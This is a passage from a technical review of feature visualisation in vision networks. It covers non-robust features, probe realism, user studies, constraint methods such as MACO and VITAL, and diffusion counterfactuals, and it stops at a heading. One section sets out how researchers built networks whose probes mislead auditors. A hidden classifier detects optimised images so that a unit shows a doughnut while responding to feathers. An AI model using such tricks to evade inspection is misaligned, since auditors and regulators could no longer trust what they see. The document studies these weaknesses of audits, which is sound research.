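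The two papers also use "low" differently. A CIFAR-10 image has no frequencies above 16 cycles along either axis, so all its frequencies count as low by the 30-cycle standard. Chen and colleagues instead express their limits as a fraction of the image's own frequency range. This may explain part of the difference between their transformers and CLIP. The training data may explain more of it, since CLIP learnt from a vast collection of captioned images, but no experiment has yet separated the two effects.

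The frequency band of an attack may hardly matter for a complete vision-language model. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on 400 multiple-choice questions. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, attacks succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies, 82% when confined to high frequencies, and 81% when unrestricted. However, random noise alone, in any band, changed about half of the model's answers. A strong attack will succeed at almost any frequency when answers are that unstable, so the similar success rates are weak evidence about which frequencies a weaker attack would need.

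## What an unnatural probe shows about a network

Researchers who want probes to look real, without the fine patterning of unconstrained ones, usually argue from three premises:

1. A probe should explain how the network behaves on the images it will meet in use.
2. Those images are natural.
3. An unnatural probe may excite a unit by a route that natural images do not use.

If these premises are true, an unnatural probe may mislead anyone who relies on it to predict the network's behaviour in use. The conclusion follows, but each premise faces a serious objection.

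### Which images count

A network computes an output for every possible array of pixels, and the images it will be given in use are only a small fraction of those arrays. If a unit responds to dogs in photographs and also to some kind of static, an account that omits the static is incomplete. How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. Someone studying why the network mislabels holiday photographs can ignore the static, but it belongs in a list of everything that could activate the unit. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) calls a visualisation method unreliable if one can change the picture it produces for a unit without changing the unit's behaviour on "relevant" test data, which leaves open what is relevant.

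A network will probably also meet unnatural images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained classifiers on five sets of small medical images and tested them on versions with noise, blur, compression and similar faults. With ordinary training, accuracy on tissue slides, averaged over the classes, fell from 88.6% to 24.9%. An adversarially trained network started lower, at 76.1%, but fell only to 45.8%. Training on faulty images might have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues did not try it. The ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly under adversarial perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel.

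A broad definition of "natural" could include blurred and compressed pictures, since they still come from cameras, but it could hardly include inputs that an attacker computes from the network's gradient. The argument for realism therefore fails for a security audit, because a prior that removes unnatural patterns would remove some of what the auditor is looking for.

### Patterns that carry real information

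The remaining premise is that unnatural patterns may work by a route that photographs do not use. The best-known evidence against it comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

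E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3, and a perturbation too small to see can shift f by 0.8 in either direction. An attack can therefore lower the average to −0.5, so the feature helps classify ordinary photographs but points to the wrong class, on average, when they are attacked.

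To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each image in a training set, perturbed the image slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a cat with an invisible perturbation towards "dog" was labelled a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

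In one version they picked the targets at random, so the visible content had almost nothing to do with the label. In another, each class always had the same target, so every cat might be labelled "dog". The table gives test accuracy in per cent for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
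| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is striking despite its lower scores, because a network that had learnt from the visible shapes would call every cat in the test set a dog and score close to zero. The network must have learnt from the perturbations, and what it learnt also held for unperturbed photographs. Mouton and colleagues repeated the experiment with random targets on their medical images. The new networks reached 59% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on a pneumonia task, where guessing gives 50%.

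Ilyas and colleagues argue that using priors to make explanations look natural hides features that the network uses. As long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people.

Later work has qualified the result. Gabriel Goh showed that the perturbations slightly strengthen the visible features of the target class, which could account for a little of the accuracy with random targets. This explains the accuracy with fixed targets less well, because the visible features in those images would lead a network to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one network but not others, and from which a new network learnt nothing useful. Some adversarial perturbations therefore depend on quirks of one set of weights, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

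Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how common such quirks are by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changed the copies' outputs, they counted it as altering a real feature of the data. Otherwise they called it an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, many of the weakest successful attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly altered features. The bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made perturbations designed not to affect the copies, then applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. The attacked network returned to the correct label for 86% of these images, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their false label. A researcher could check a probe in the same two ways, by showing it to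 retrained copies of the tested network and by shifting it slightly.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that a truly useful feature should help under any training method. They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained with labels, then trained new networks on them using labels and using three methods that need no labels: matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They divided each score by the same method's score on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial images also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even with the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

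Shortcuts are less of a problem for probes than they might seem, because a probe is meant to reveal whatever the tested network uses, including shortcuts. Methods that learn without labels also gain little from learning a pattern that is mainly useful for predicting a label.

A bigger limitation is that these experiments differ from actual probes. The perturbations were small and most started from photographs, so they show that some invisible patterns carry information, but not that the patterning in a given probe does. The search procedure also affects how a probe looks. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimised images to match text descriptions according to CLIP. Adjusting the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. When they instead built the image as a sum of layers from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224 pixels, with random shifts and added noise during the search, the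 results were recognisable scenes with a spectrum close to 1/f². CLIP's gradient can lead to both kinds of image, so a noisy probe does not mean that the network responds only to noise.

### Whether photographs take the same route

If a probe excites a unit in the way photographs do, the probe and the photographs should also activate similar units in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this for the class units in the last layer of Inception-V1, the convolutional network used to develop much of feature visualisation. They chose class units because we know what these should respond to. The probes came from the method of *Feature Visualization*, which includes some constraints, so unconstrained images might match photographs less well.

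For each layer they computed the rank correlation r between the activations that two images produce, and put it on a scale:

score = (r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r is the correlation between a probe and photographs of its own class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.30, and a cat probe and a cat photograph at 0.32, the score is 0.1.

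Through the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity scores were roughly zero, meaning that the activations for a cat probe were no more similar to those for cat photographs than the activations for flower or pizza photographs were. The scores rose only in the last third.

The low scores continued from the earliest layers into layers that researchers describe as responding to parts of objects. Low scores in the earliest layers alone would be harmless, because a picture can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. The scale slightly underrates probes, because photographs of one class share backgrounds as well as objects, and a good probe should leave the backgrounds out. That could explain a score of 0.7, but it is unlikely to explain a score near zero.

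This is the most direct evidence for the premise about different routes, although it covers one network and one way of making probes. It need not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, because a non-robust feature might contribute weakly to the response to every photograph, while a probe drives that feature to an extreme. The correlation over a whole layer would then be low even though the network also uses the feature for photographs. Nobody in this exchange has tested that explanation.

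### Networks built to deceive

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which probes and normal behaviour have nothing to do with each other. In one of them, a unit A responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a doughnut. The construction uses an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced by feature visualisation. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

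A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Suppose k = 100, F = 8 and D = 2. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A is 8. For an optimised image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A is 2, the doughnut unit's activation. Activation maximisation starts from noise, which E classifies as artificial, so the gradient leads towards doughnuts from the first step. Installing such circuits for every class in Inception-V1 reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

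The other construction needs no classifier. Optimised images usually excite units much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay silent until the activation exceeds the natural range. During optimisation, these added units become active and determine the resulting image. All 512 units in one layer gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

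Ordinary training is unlikely to produce either construction, and a deceiver needs access to the weights. The constructions matter mainly for audits, because a company could give a regulator a network whose probes look harmless. They also give a reason to make probes realistic. The doughnut circuit works only as long as its classifier can tell probes from photographs, and the silent units work only on activations that photographs never reach. However, real photographs are not a complete defence. Geirhos and colleagues cite 2024 work in which researchers manipulated a network so that the photographs that most excite its units were also misleading.

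### What a maximum leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on how well a unit's extremes can predict its other activations. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give the unit its lowest and highest activations, and that those activations are 0 and 1. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is then never wrong by more than 0.5. No way of reading the probes can guarantee a smaller error, even if one knows that the unit belongs to a neural network or is piecewise linear, because for any such unit there is another with the same extremes but very different activations in between. There is also no guaranteed way to tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the minimum or the maximum.

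The inputs that minimize and maximize a unit's activation reliably predict its response to other inputs only under very strong assumptions, such as that the unit is linear and has a single input. For example, a unit with two inputs between 0 and 1 might have the activation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights are positive and add up to 1. Its minimum is 0 at (0, 0) and its maximum is 1 at (1, 1), whatever the weights are. At (1, 0) its activation is w₁, which could be 0.1 or 0.9 and can't be inferred from the extremes.

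The theorem concerns only worst-case guarantees, so probes may still often be informative about the units that training actually produces. It is also not an argument for realistic probes, because the photograph that most excites a unit is an extreme too, and knowing it leaves the unit's responses to other images just as unconstrained. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

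### How well people can predict a unit

A probe that explains a unit should help people predict what else will excite it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit of Inception-V1, nine that excited it strongly and nine that excited it least. They then had to pick which of two new photographs excited the unit strongly. The references were either synthetic images, made by the method of *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet.

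People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. A second experiment found a wider gap, and people experienced with neural networks did no better in it than lay people. Using units that researchers had picked for their easily interpreted probes did not significantly change the result.

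The natural references may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were also photographs that excite the unit strongly. Borowski and colleagues answer that explanations are mainly meant to account for natural inputs, but this assumes the argument's first premise. Photographs can also lead a participant to the right answer for the wrong reason, if the participant relies on the branch when the unit responds only to the bird.

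Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and had to say which copy excited the unit more. The paper also reports an online repeat of the original task with 260 people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing gives 50%.

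| Experiment | Synthetic references | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment (10 people) | 82 | 92 | near 50 |
| Two photographs, second experiment (23 people) | 72 | 91 | not tested |
| Two photographs, online (260 people) | 65 | 84 | not tested |
| Covered patches (50 people per condition) | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

Photographs lost their lead in the task with covered patches, as expected if some of that lead had come from shared context. But synthetic images did not overtake them, although separating causes from context is supposed to be optimisation's main strength. The task may be too crude to show a difference, since always choosing the copy that left the main object visible, without looking at any references, scored 63%.

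Photographs are also more helpful than synthetic images in networks other than Inception-V1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the task with two photographs on 767 units from nine networks. Photographs helped more in every network tested with both kinds of reference, which excluded the two vision transformers because there was no accepted method of making synthetic images for them. Both kinds of reference gave only a shallow understanding of the units. In the two networks tested with images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to chance with synthetic references.

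One of the nine networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and its synthetic images helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that some of the difficulty comes from the network, not the probe.

Accuracy in these experiments depends on both the probe and the viewer, which suggests a limit on what we can learn from it. If a unit responds to fine patterning, a perfectly faithful probe will show that patterning, and people will be unable to find it in photographs. The results are good evidence that synthetic images of this kind help people less than photographs do, but much weaker evidence that the images are wrong about the network.

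### A stronger response than a face produces

A recent case shows how hard it is to interpret a very strong response. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a brain encoder, a network that predicts brain activity from what a person sees. This encoder takes the activations of a video network and predicts the signal a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They optimised still images to raise the predicted activity of one brain area above that of the rest of the cortex. One target was the fusiform face area, which in people responds more to faces than to other objects.

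The optimised image gave a predicted response of 0.339 in the face area. A photograph of a face gave 0.080, a line drawing of a face 0.039, and random noise −0.020. The predicted response to the optimised image was about four times the response to the photograph, or 3.6 times if both are measured relative to the response to noise.

The size of this response proves little. The set of all images includes the photographs, so a successful search over all images must find one that excites the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. A large margin is unsurprising too, because many tiny changes that follow the gradient can add up to a large effect, whatever the unit detects. The test also used only one photograph, and a fairer comparison would have used whichever of several thousand face photographs excited the unit most.

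The appearance of the images is better evidence. All five runs for the face area produced facial features such as eyes, noses and jaw outlines, while runs for other areas with the same settings produced edges, streaks or parallel lines. Bladon and Bent used no image generator, because a face might have come from the generator instead of the encoder, but they restricted the search to coarse detail and, in the main runs, to shades of grey. When they allowed colour, the response was almost the same, 0.343, but fine texture covered the face. They attribute part of that response to the texture, which they could not have detected from the number alone. The image that produced the strongest response was not always the one that looked most like a face.

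So the encoder has learnt to associate this area with something face-like, although nobody programmed that association. This doesn't show that the brain would respond in the same way, because the encoder learnt from recordings of people watching ordinary videos, and that training didn't test its predictions for images like these. Bladon and Bent did not record any brain activity, and they leave it to future work to compare the images with real recordings or show them to people.

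## Constraints designed by hand

Bladon and Bent kept their images coarse and mostly grey. This is a constraint designed by hand, a rule about how images should look that needs no trained image generator. *Feature Visualization* ranks constraints from weak to strong, starting with an unconstrained search and ending with a dataset of photographs, which show the bird together with its branch. Penalties on fine detail are near the weak end, random transformations are somewhat stronger, and trained generators are close to the dataset. Two later methods, MACO and VITAL, fall between transformations and generators because they use measurements of real photographs.

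### Penalties on fine detail

The usual objective is the activation minus a weighted penalty:

maximise a(x) − λ · R(x)

Here R(x) should be large for unnatural images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Nobody has a formula for R that captures everything natural about an image, so researchers use rough substitutes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that each substitute implies a probability distribution over images. Features that are more probable under that distribution show up in the probe.

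A common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a single row it is

R(x) = Σ |xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|ᵝ

with β = 1 in the basic version. Take a row of 224 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A faint pattern that alternates between two values 0.1 apart has a penalty of 22.3, while a single jump from black to white has a penalty of 1. Total variation can therefore remove pixel-scale patterning and leave an isolated edge mostly alone. But fur and grass also consist of many small differences, and they go too.

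*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), which introduced this penalty to the field, favoured a β above 1 because lower values left artifacts, with changes in brightness concentrated at isolated points or lines. A higher β spreads these changes out but also blurs edges. A jump of 1 has the same penalty as ten steps of 0.1 when β is 1, but ten times the penalty when β is 2, so edges turn into ramps. A β below 1 would match the brightness differences in photographs better, but it makes the artifacts worse.

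Another option is to blur the image slightly after every step. A blur multiplies the strength of each wave in the image by a factor g(f), which is smaller at higher frequencies. A gradient step of size η on the penalty ½ · c(f) · strength² multiplies it by 1 − η · c(f), so blurring is equivalent to penalizing each frequency with c(f) = (1 − g(f))/η. It has the same drawback, because a sharp edge contains waves of all frequencies and loses its sharpness when the high ones are weakened. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, reduces this problem a little.

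These penalties are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values, much as *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) did. It applies them to a newer kind of unit, sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a network's activations found by a second network trained to reconstruct those activations from a few active components.

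### Random shifts, rotations and scalings

Instead of penalising fine detail, one can require the probe to work after small random changes. The objective becomes the average activation over a set of transformations τ:

maximise E[ a(τ(x)) ]

At each step the program applies a random transformation to the image and backpropagates the gradient through that transformation. *Feature Visualization* made its images with shifts of up to 16 pixels, scalings of up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees and then another shift of up to 8 pixels.

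Averaging a linear unit's activation over small shifts of the image weakens the effect of fine patterns much more than that of coarse ones. Suppose the image moves sideways by −8 to 8 pixels, which gives 17 positions. Stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel raise the activation in one position and lower it in the next, so only 1/17 of their effect remains in the average. A wave with one cycle across 224 pixels keeps 99% of its effect. Rotation also disturbs alignment, since turning the image by 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels.

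For a linear unit, these constraints all amount to blurring the gradient. Transformations preserve edges better than penalties do because real units are not linear. A channel that detects edges still responds when the edge shifts, while a pattern that works only when it lines up with the network's sampling grid fails in most positions. A fine texture that excites the unit in every position will also survive, as it should if the aim is to show what the unit detects.

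*Probing the Probes* (2025) still relies on this remedy. However, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) write in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that no number of them is enough for modern architectures.

### Fourier coordinates

The next technique changes the numbers that the search adjusts. Instead of pixels, it adjusts a list z with one complex number for each wave, and builds the image as

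x = F⁻¹(w · z)

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together, and w(f) is a fixed weight such as 1/f. The weight acts twice. It scales the gradient that reaches z, and then it scales the effect of the change in z on the image. With plain gradient ascent, a wave of 100 cycles therefore moves only 1/10,000 as far as a wave of one cycle with the same gradient.

This changes the path of the search but not the optima. Every image is still available, and the gradient at a peak of the activation is zero, so it stays zero when multiplied by any weight. Suppose an image can vary in only two ways, by a coarse wave and by a fine one, and the activation has one peak where the coarse wave is strong and another where the fine wave is strong. At the starting image, the gradient is 1 for the coarse wave and 2 for the fine one, so ordinary ascent moves mainly towards the fine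 peak. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the steps are in the ratio 1 to 0.02, and the search moves towards the coarse peak instead. This kind of rescaling is known as preconditioning in optimisation theory.

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the rescaling leads to different peaks or only reaches the same ones sooner. Its searches kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so they had not converged, and the rescaling may only have sped them up. But the rescaling also seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other constraint switched off, which suggests that it leads to different peaks. A probe made this way therefore depends partly on when the researcher stops the search.

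When images are optimized in Fourier coordinates, the weights on the frequencies matter more than the coordinates themselves. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used Fourier coordinates with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and attributed the suppression of fine artifacts to the coordinates. But their published update has no frequency weights. An unweighted Fourier transform only rotates the coordinate axes, so gradient ascent takes exactly the same steps as it would in pixels. Their random transformations are a more likely cause of the suppression.

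*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) compared the classical techniques on a new kind of network, the image generator Stable Diffusion, by optimising its compressed images instead of pixels. Dividing the gradient by frequency, another form of preconditioning, matched or improved the results in nearly every comparison. The best choice of other settings depended on the unit. Individual channels gave better pictures with total variation and a blurred gradient, while sparse autoencoder features in the same layer did better without either. One of these features produced a muddy texture at first, but with stronger random transformations it produced something like cables, which also appeared in the training images that activated it.

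Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all this by eye, mostly on six units of each kind. Every search that started from random noise ended in noise, so they started from images that Stable Diffusion had made while they amplified the unit. They ran that comparison before tuning the other constraints, so the full set of constraints might still have worked from noise. But some of the realism in their final images may come from the starting images.

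### Several resolutions at once

Direct Ascent Synthesis, the method Fort and Whitaker used to get recognisable scenes out of CLIP, needs no measurements of photographs either. It builds the image from components Pᵣ of r by r pixels, enlarges each one to full size and adds them:

x = ½ + ½ · tanh( Σ resize(Pᵣ) ), with r from 1 to 224

The function tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components together.

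The finest component alone could produce practically any image, so the formula rules out almost nothing, and its effect is probably similar to that of the Fourier weights. A wave with one cycle fits into almost every component, and one number in a coarse component controls thousands of pixels. A wave with 100 cycles needs a component at least 200 pixels wide, so only the 25 finest can represent it properly. With plain gradient ascent, which Fort and Whitaker use, the same gradient moves the one-cycle wave hundreds of times further than the 100-cycle wave. They say they have no complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial solutions.

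Fort and Whitaker found that the method needs random shifts and noise as well as the components. Each step averages the gradient over 32 copies of the image, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise. In their ablation, adding these altered copies and using three CLIP models at once gave some structure to a search over pixels, but only the full method produced a coherent picture. They show this with example images, not scores. Some CLIP models worked badly, and they could not identify why.

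Their aim was to make pictures rather than probes. Images optimized with CLIP tend to spell out the name of the requested object, so the method subtracts a term for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" from the objective. Another subtracted term discourages several overlapping images. The results look better, but a probe should show CLIP's tendency to respond to written words, because it is a real property of the model.

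### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues noticed that Fourier weights stop working in some newer networks. They averaged the spectra of a vision transformer's probes for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found far more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. They had not seen this in older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, makes the preference for coarse waves a fixed rule.

Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which says where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over the ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

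x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r = E|F(photograph)|

This halves the number of values to search and removes the weight λ. The method still applies random noise and random crops, which cover a quarter of the image on average.

MACO does not keep an image within the natural image distribution, although *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it for that reason. The magnitudes leave out most of what makes a picture. In *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks* (2021), a photograph with its own magnitudes and random phases is unrecognisable, while the same photograph with its own phases and random magnitudes only acquires some cloudy blotches. *MaxEnt power spectrum estimation using the Fourier transform for irregularly sampled data* (2011) swapped the phases of a mandrill and a portrait, and each new image looked like the picture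 that supplied its phases. The magnitudes determine only how alike pixels are, on average, at each distance and direction. *Modelling local phase of images and textures with applications in phase denoising* (2018) explains that edges depend on phase, because they form where many waves change together.

A four-pixel example shows what a search can do with this freedom. The rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, −½, ½) both have Fourier magnitudes of 1 at every frequency, but the first has all its energy in one pixel, while the second spreads it evenly across all four. Fixed magnitudes limit how much fine detail the whole image contains but not where it appears, so the search can still concentrate it in a patch that excites the unit. This may be why Zhou and colleagues still found high-frequency artifacts in many MACO images for DINOv3, a recent vision network.

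The rule is also too strict. Few photographs have exactly average magnitudes, and a photograph of clear sky has much less fine detail than MACO puts into every probe. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that a probe may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature.

Six other classifiers recognised between 48% and 97% of the MACO images, depending on the classifier and the tested network, compared with 20% to 64% for weighted Fourier coordinates. But the ablation suggests that much of this advantage comes from the transformations. On FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), MACO scored 208 with its crops and noise, and the Fourier method scored 259 with its own transformations. Without any transformations, MACO was slightly worse, scoring 325 against 313.

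The study with people is more encouraging. Fel and colleagues gave 174 participants Zimmermann and colleagues' task with two partly covered copies of a photograph. MACO images raised the odds of a correct answer 2 to 2.5 times compared with no probe. Images from the Fourier method gave no significant improvement. In a pilot, people without probes were right 83% of the time because the patch often covered only background in one of the copies. The main study therefore used harder pairs. It tested only class units, so recognising the object may have been enough to answer correctly.

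### Matching internal activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) drops activation maximisation. It starts with about 50 reference images. For a class unit, these are random photographs of the class, and for a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. The method then searches for an image whose activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

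The method compares distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 at three positions in the probe, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 in a reference photograph. The target for the lowest probe value, 0.2, is the lowest reference value, 0.1. Likewise, the target for 0.5 is 0.3, and the target for 0.9 is 0.4. The loss is the mean squared difference, here 0.1, and the search uses its gradient to change the image. If there are several references, the method first averages their sorted lists.

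This discourages the repeated eyes and wings that fill many probes. An image covered in eyes has high values of an eye channel at many positions, whereas a photograph of a dog has them at only a few. But sorting discards the positions, so the loss does not require the eyes to be above the nose. Consistent with this, Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic local structure in images of a Persian cat and a husky, and poor results for complex subjects such as an ambulance. For one vision transformer, the scorpion and the water snake were not clearly visible.

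The table shows the percentage of probes that the tested network and CLIP, used as an outside check, each assigned to the intended class. DeepInversion is an earlier method that raises the class score while matching simpler activation statistics.

| Images | ResNet50: tested network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-16: tested network | ViT-L-16: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 21.3 | 6.7 | 25.3 | 1.7 |
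| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | not available | not available |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.8 | 68.2 |
| Photographs | not reported | 69.1 | not reported | 64.8 |

The tested network's own scores are weak evidence for VITAL, since an image with the same activations as photographs of a class, right up to the last layers, will almost inevitably be assigned to that class. CLIP's classifications are better evidence that the probes are recognisable, but they don't measure realism, because for the transformer CLIP recognised more of the probes than of the photographs. On ResNet50, DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL (36 against 59). MACO's scores are low compared with the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues measured with other classifiers on a similar network, which suggests that image size and other settings matter a great deal.

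Görgün and colleagues compared probe images made by VITAL and MACO with the 50 photographs that most excite each unit inside ResNet50. When a probe was paired with one of these photographs, the VITAL image excited the unit more in about 56% of pairings, and the MACO image in only 26%. A search over all images should easily beat the photographs, so MACO's constraints, or its settings in this comparison, kept its images far from the unit's maximum activation.

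Görgün and colleagues also ran two user studies. In the larger one, 58 people rated how well probes matched a class name and, separately, the photographs that excite an inner unit. They also described probes in their own words. VITAL did best on all three measures. The comparison with photographs favours it by design, because VITAL optimises its images to resemble such photographs. The descriptions are more convincing, and those of VITAL images were much closer in meaning to the true class. In the other study, 42 people did the task with covered patches. For inner units, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier coordinates. The results include no group without probes, so it is hard to tell how much the images helped.

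### Whether the branch comes back

VITAL starts from photographs in which what excites a unit appears alongside things that don't, although synthesis was meant to separate the two. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem. If a unit detects part of an animal's face, many of its reference patches will also contain grass. The grass will activate other channels, so matching the distributions will put grass into the probe.

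The method multiplies each activation by its relevance before sorting. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the chosen unit, dividing its activation among the units of each earlier layer according to how much they contributed. In one example, a channel that responded to an ear and one that responded to the background were both strongly active, but only the first was relevant to an ear detector. Weighting by relevance should therefore discount grass that is merely present in an image, but not grass that the network uses.

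How well this works depends on how well the relevance scores, which are estimates, track causes. More importantly, the standard version for class units leaves these scores out, so its objective contains only the earlier layers. Two networks that differ only in the weights of their last layer would then get the same probe for "rabbit", even if one relied on ears and the other on grass. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the stem faded and mainly the cap remained. They treat this as a choice between a picture that people understand and one that is faithful to the network, and for a probe, faithfulness should usually take priority.

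Görgün and colleagues tested how directly the content of the reference photographs enters the probe image by adding 5, 10 or 20 photographs from outside the class. CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively, although the tested network had not changed. That network still put more than 99.8% of the probes in the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal the contamination. Backgrounds that appear in most photographs of a class can surely alter the probe too, since unrelated photographs changed it this much.

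So the accidental correlations return for class units, and for inner units they return to the extent that the relevance scores are wrong. This makes one of VITAL's more interesting findings hard to interpret. The class "pineapple" in ResNet50 depends on units whose probes show groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show such groups. They may be right, but the reference patches probably show groups too. Testing the units on photographs of a single pineapple against a plain background would help to settle whether they respond only to groups.

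## Steering a diffusion model with the tested network

Hand-designed constraints capture only part of what makes an image realistic. A diffusion model learns much more of this from photographs. Researchers often combine a diffusion model with the tested network to make counterfactual images, which show what would have to change in a photograph for the network to classify it differently.

### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

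Let x be the photograph, f the tested network and y the target class. The usual approach is to look for an image x′ that makes this sum small:

λ · L(f(x′), y) + d(x′, x)

L is small when f gives y a high probability, d measures the distance between the two images, and λ sets how much weight the class gets.

An adversarial attack minimises much the same sum. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that the search for a counterfactual can therefore collapse into an attack. The distance term makes this more likely. Changing all 150,528 numbers in an image by 1/255, which nobody can see, moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.5. Painting a beard on a 40-by-40-pixel patch, with a change of 0.3 in each colour value, moves it by 20.8. The sums of the absolute changes are 590 and 1,440 respectively. If both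 changes flip the decision, either distance favours the invisible one.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore set three conditions. The network must assign the target class with high probability, the image must be as close as possible to a natural one, and the change must be the smallest meaningful one that alters the class. A photograph with changes of 1/255 per pixel still looks exactly like a photograph, so in one sense adversarial examples meet the condition of realism, although the paper says they fail it. Adversarial examples lack a change that a person can see and describe. The difference between them and counterfactuals thus depends partly on human eyesight, since invisible perturbations can carry information that the network uses, as Ilyas and colleagues showed.

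A change can be meaningful without producing a convincing member of the target class. When Augustin and colleagues set "bee" as the target, several networks became more confident that an image showed a bee once it contained added flowers, even though it contained no bee. These images are still good counterfactuals because they show that the networks treat flowers as evidence for bees. The networks learned this from training photographs in which the flowers are often much larger than the bee.

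### The guidance formula

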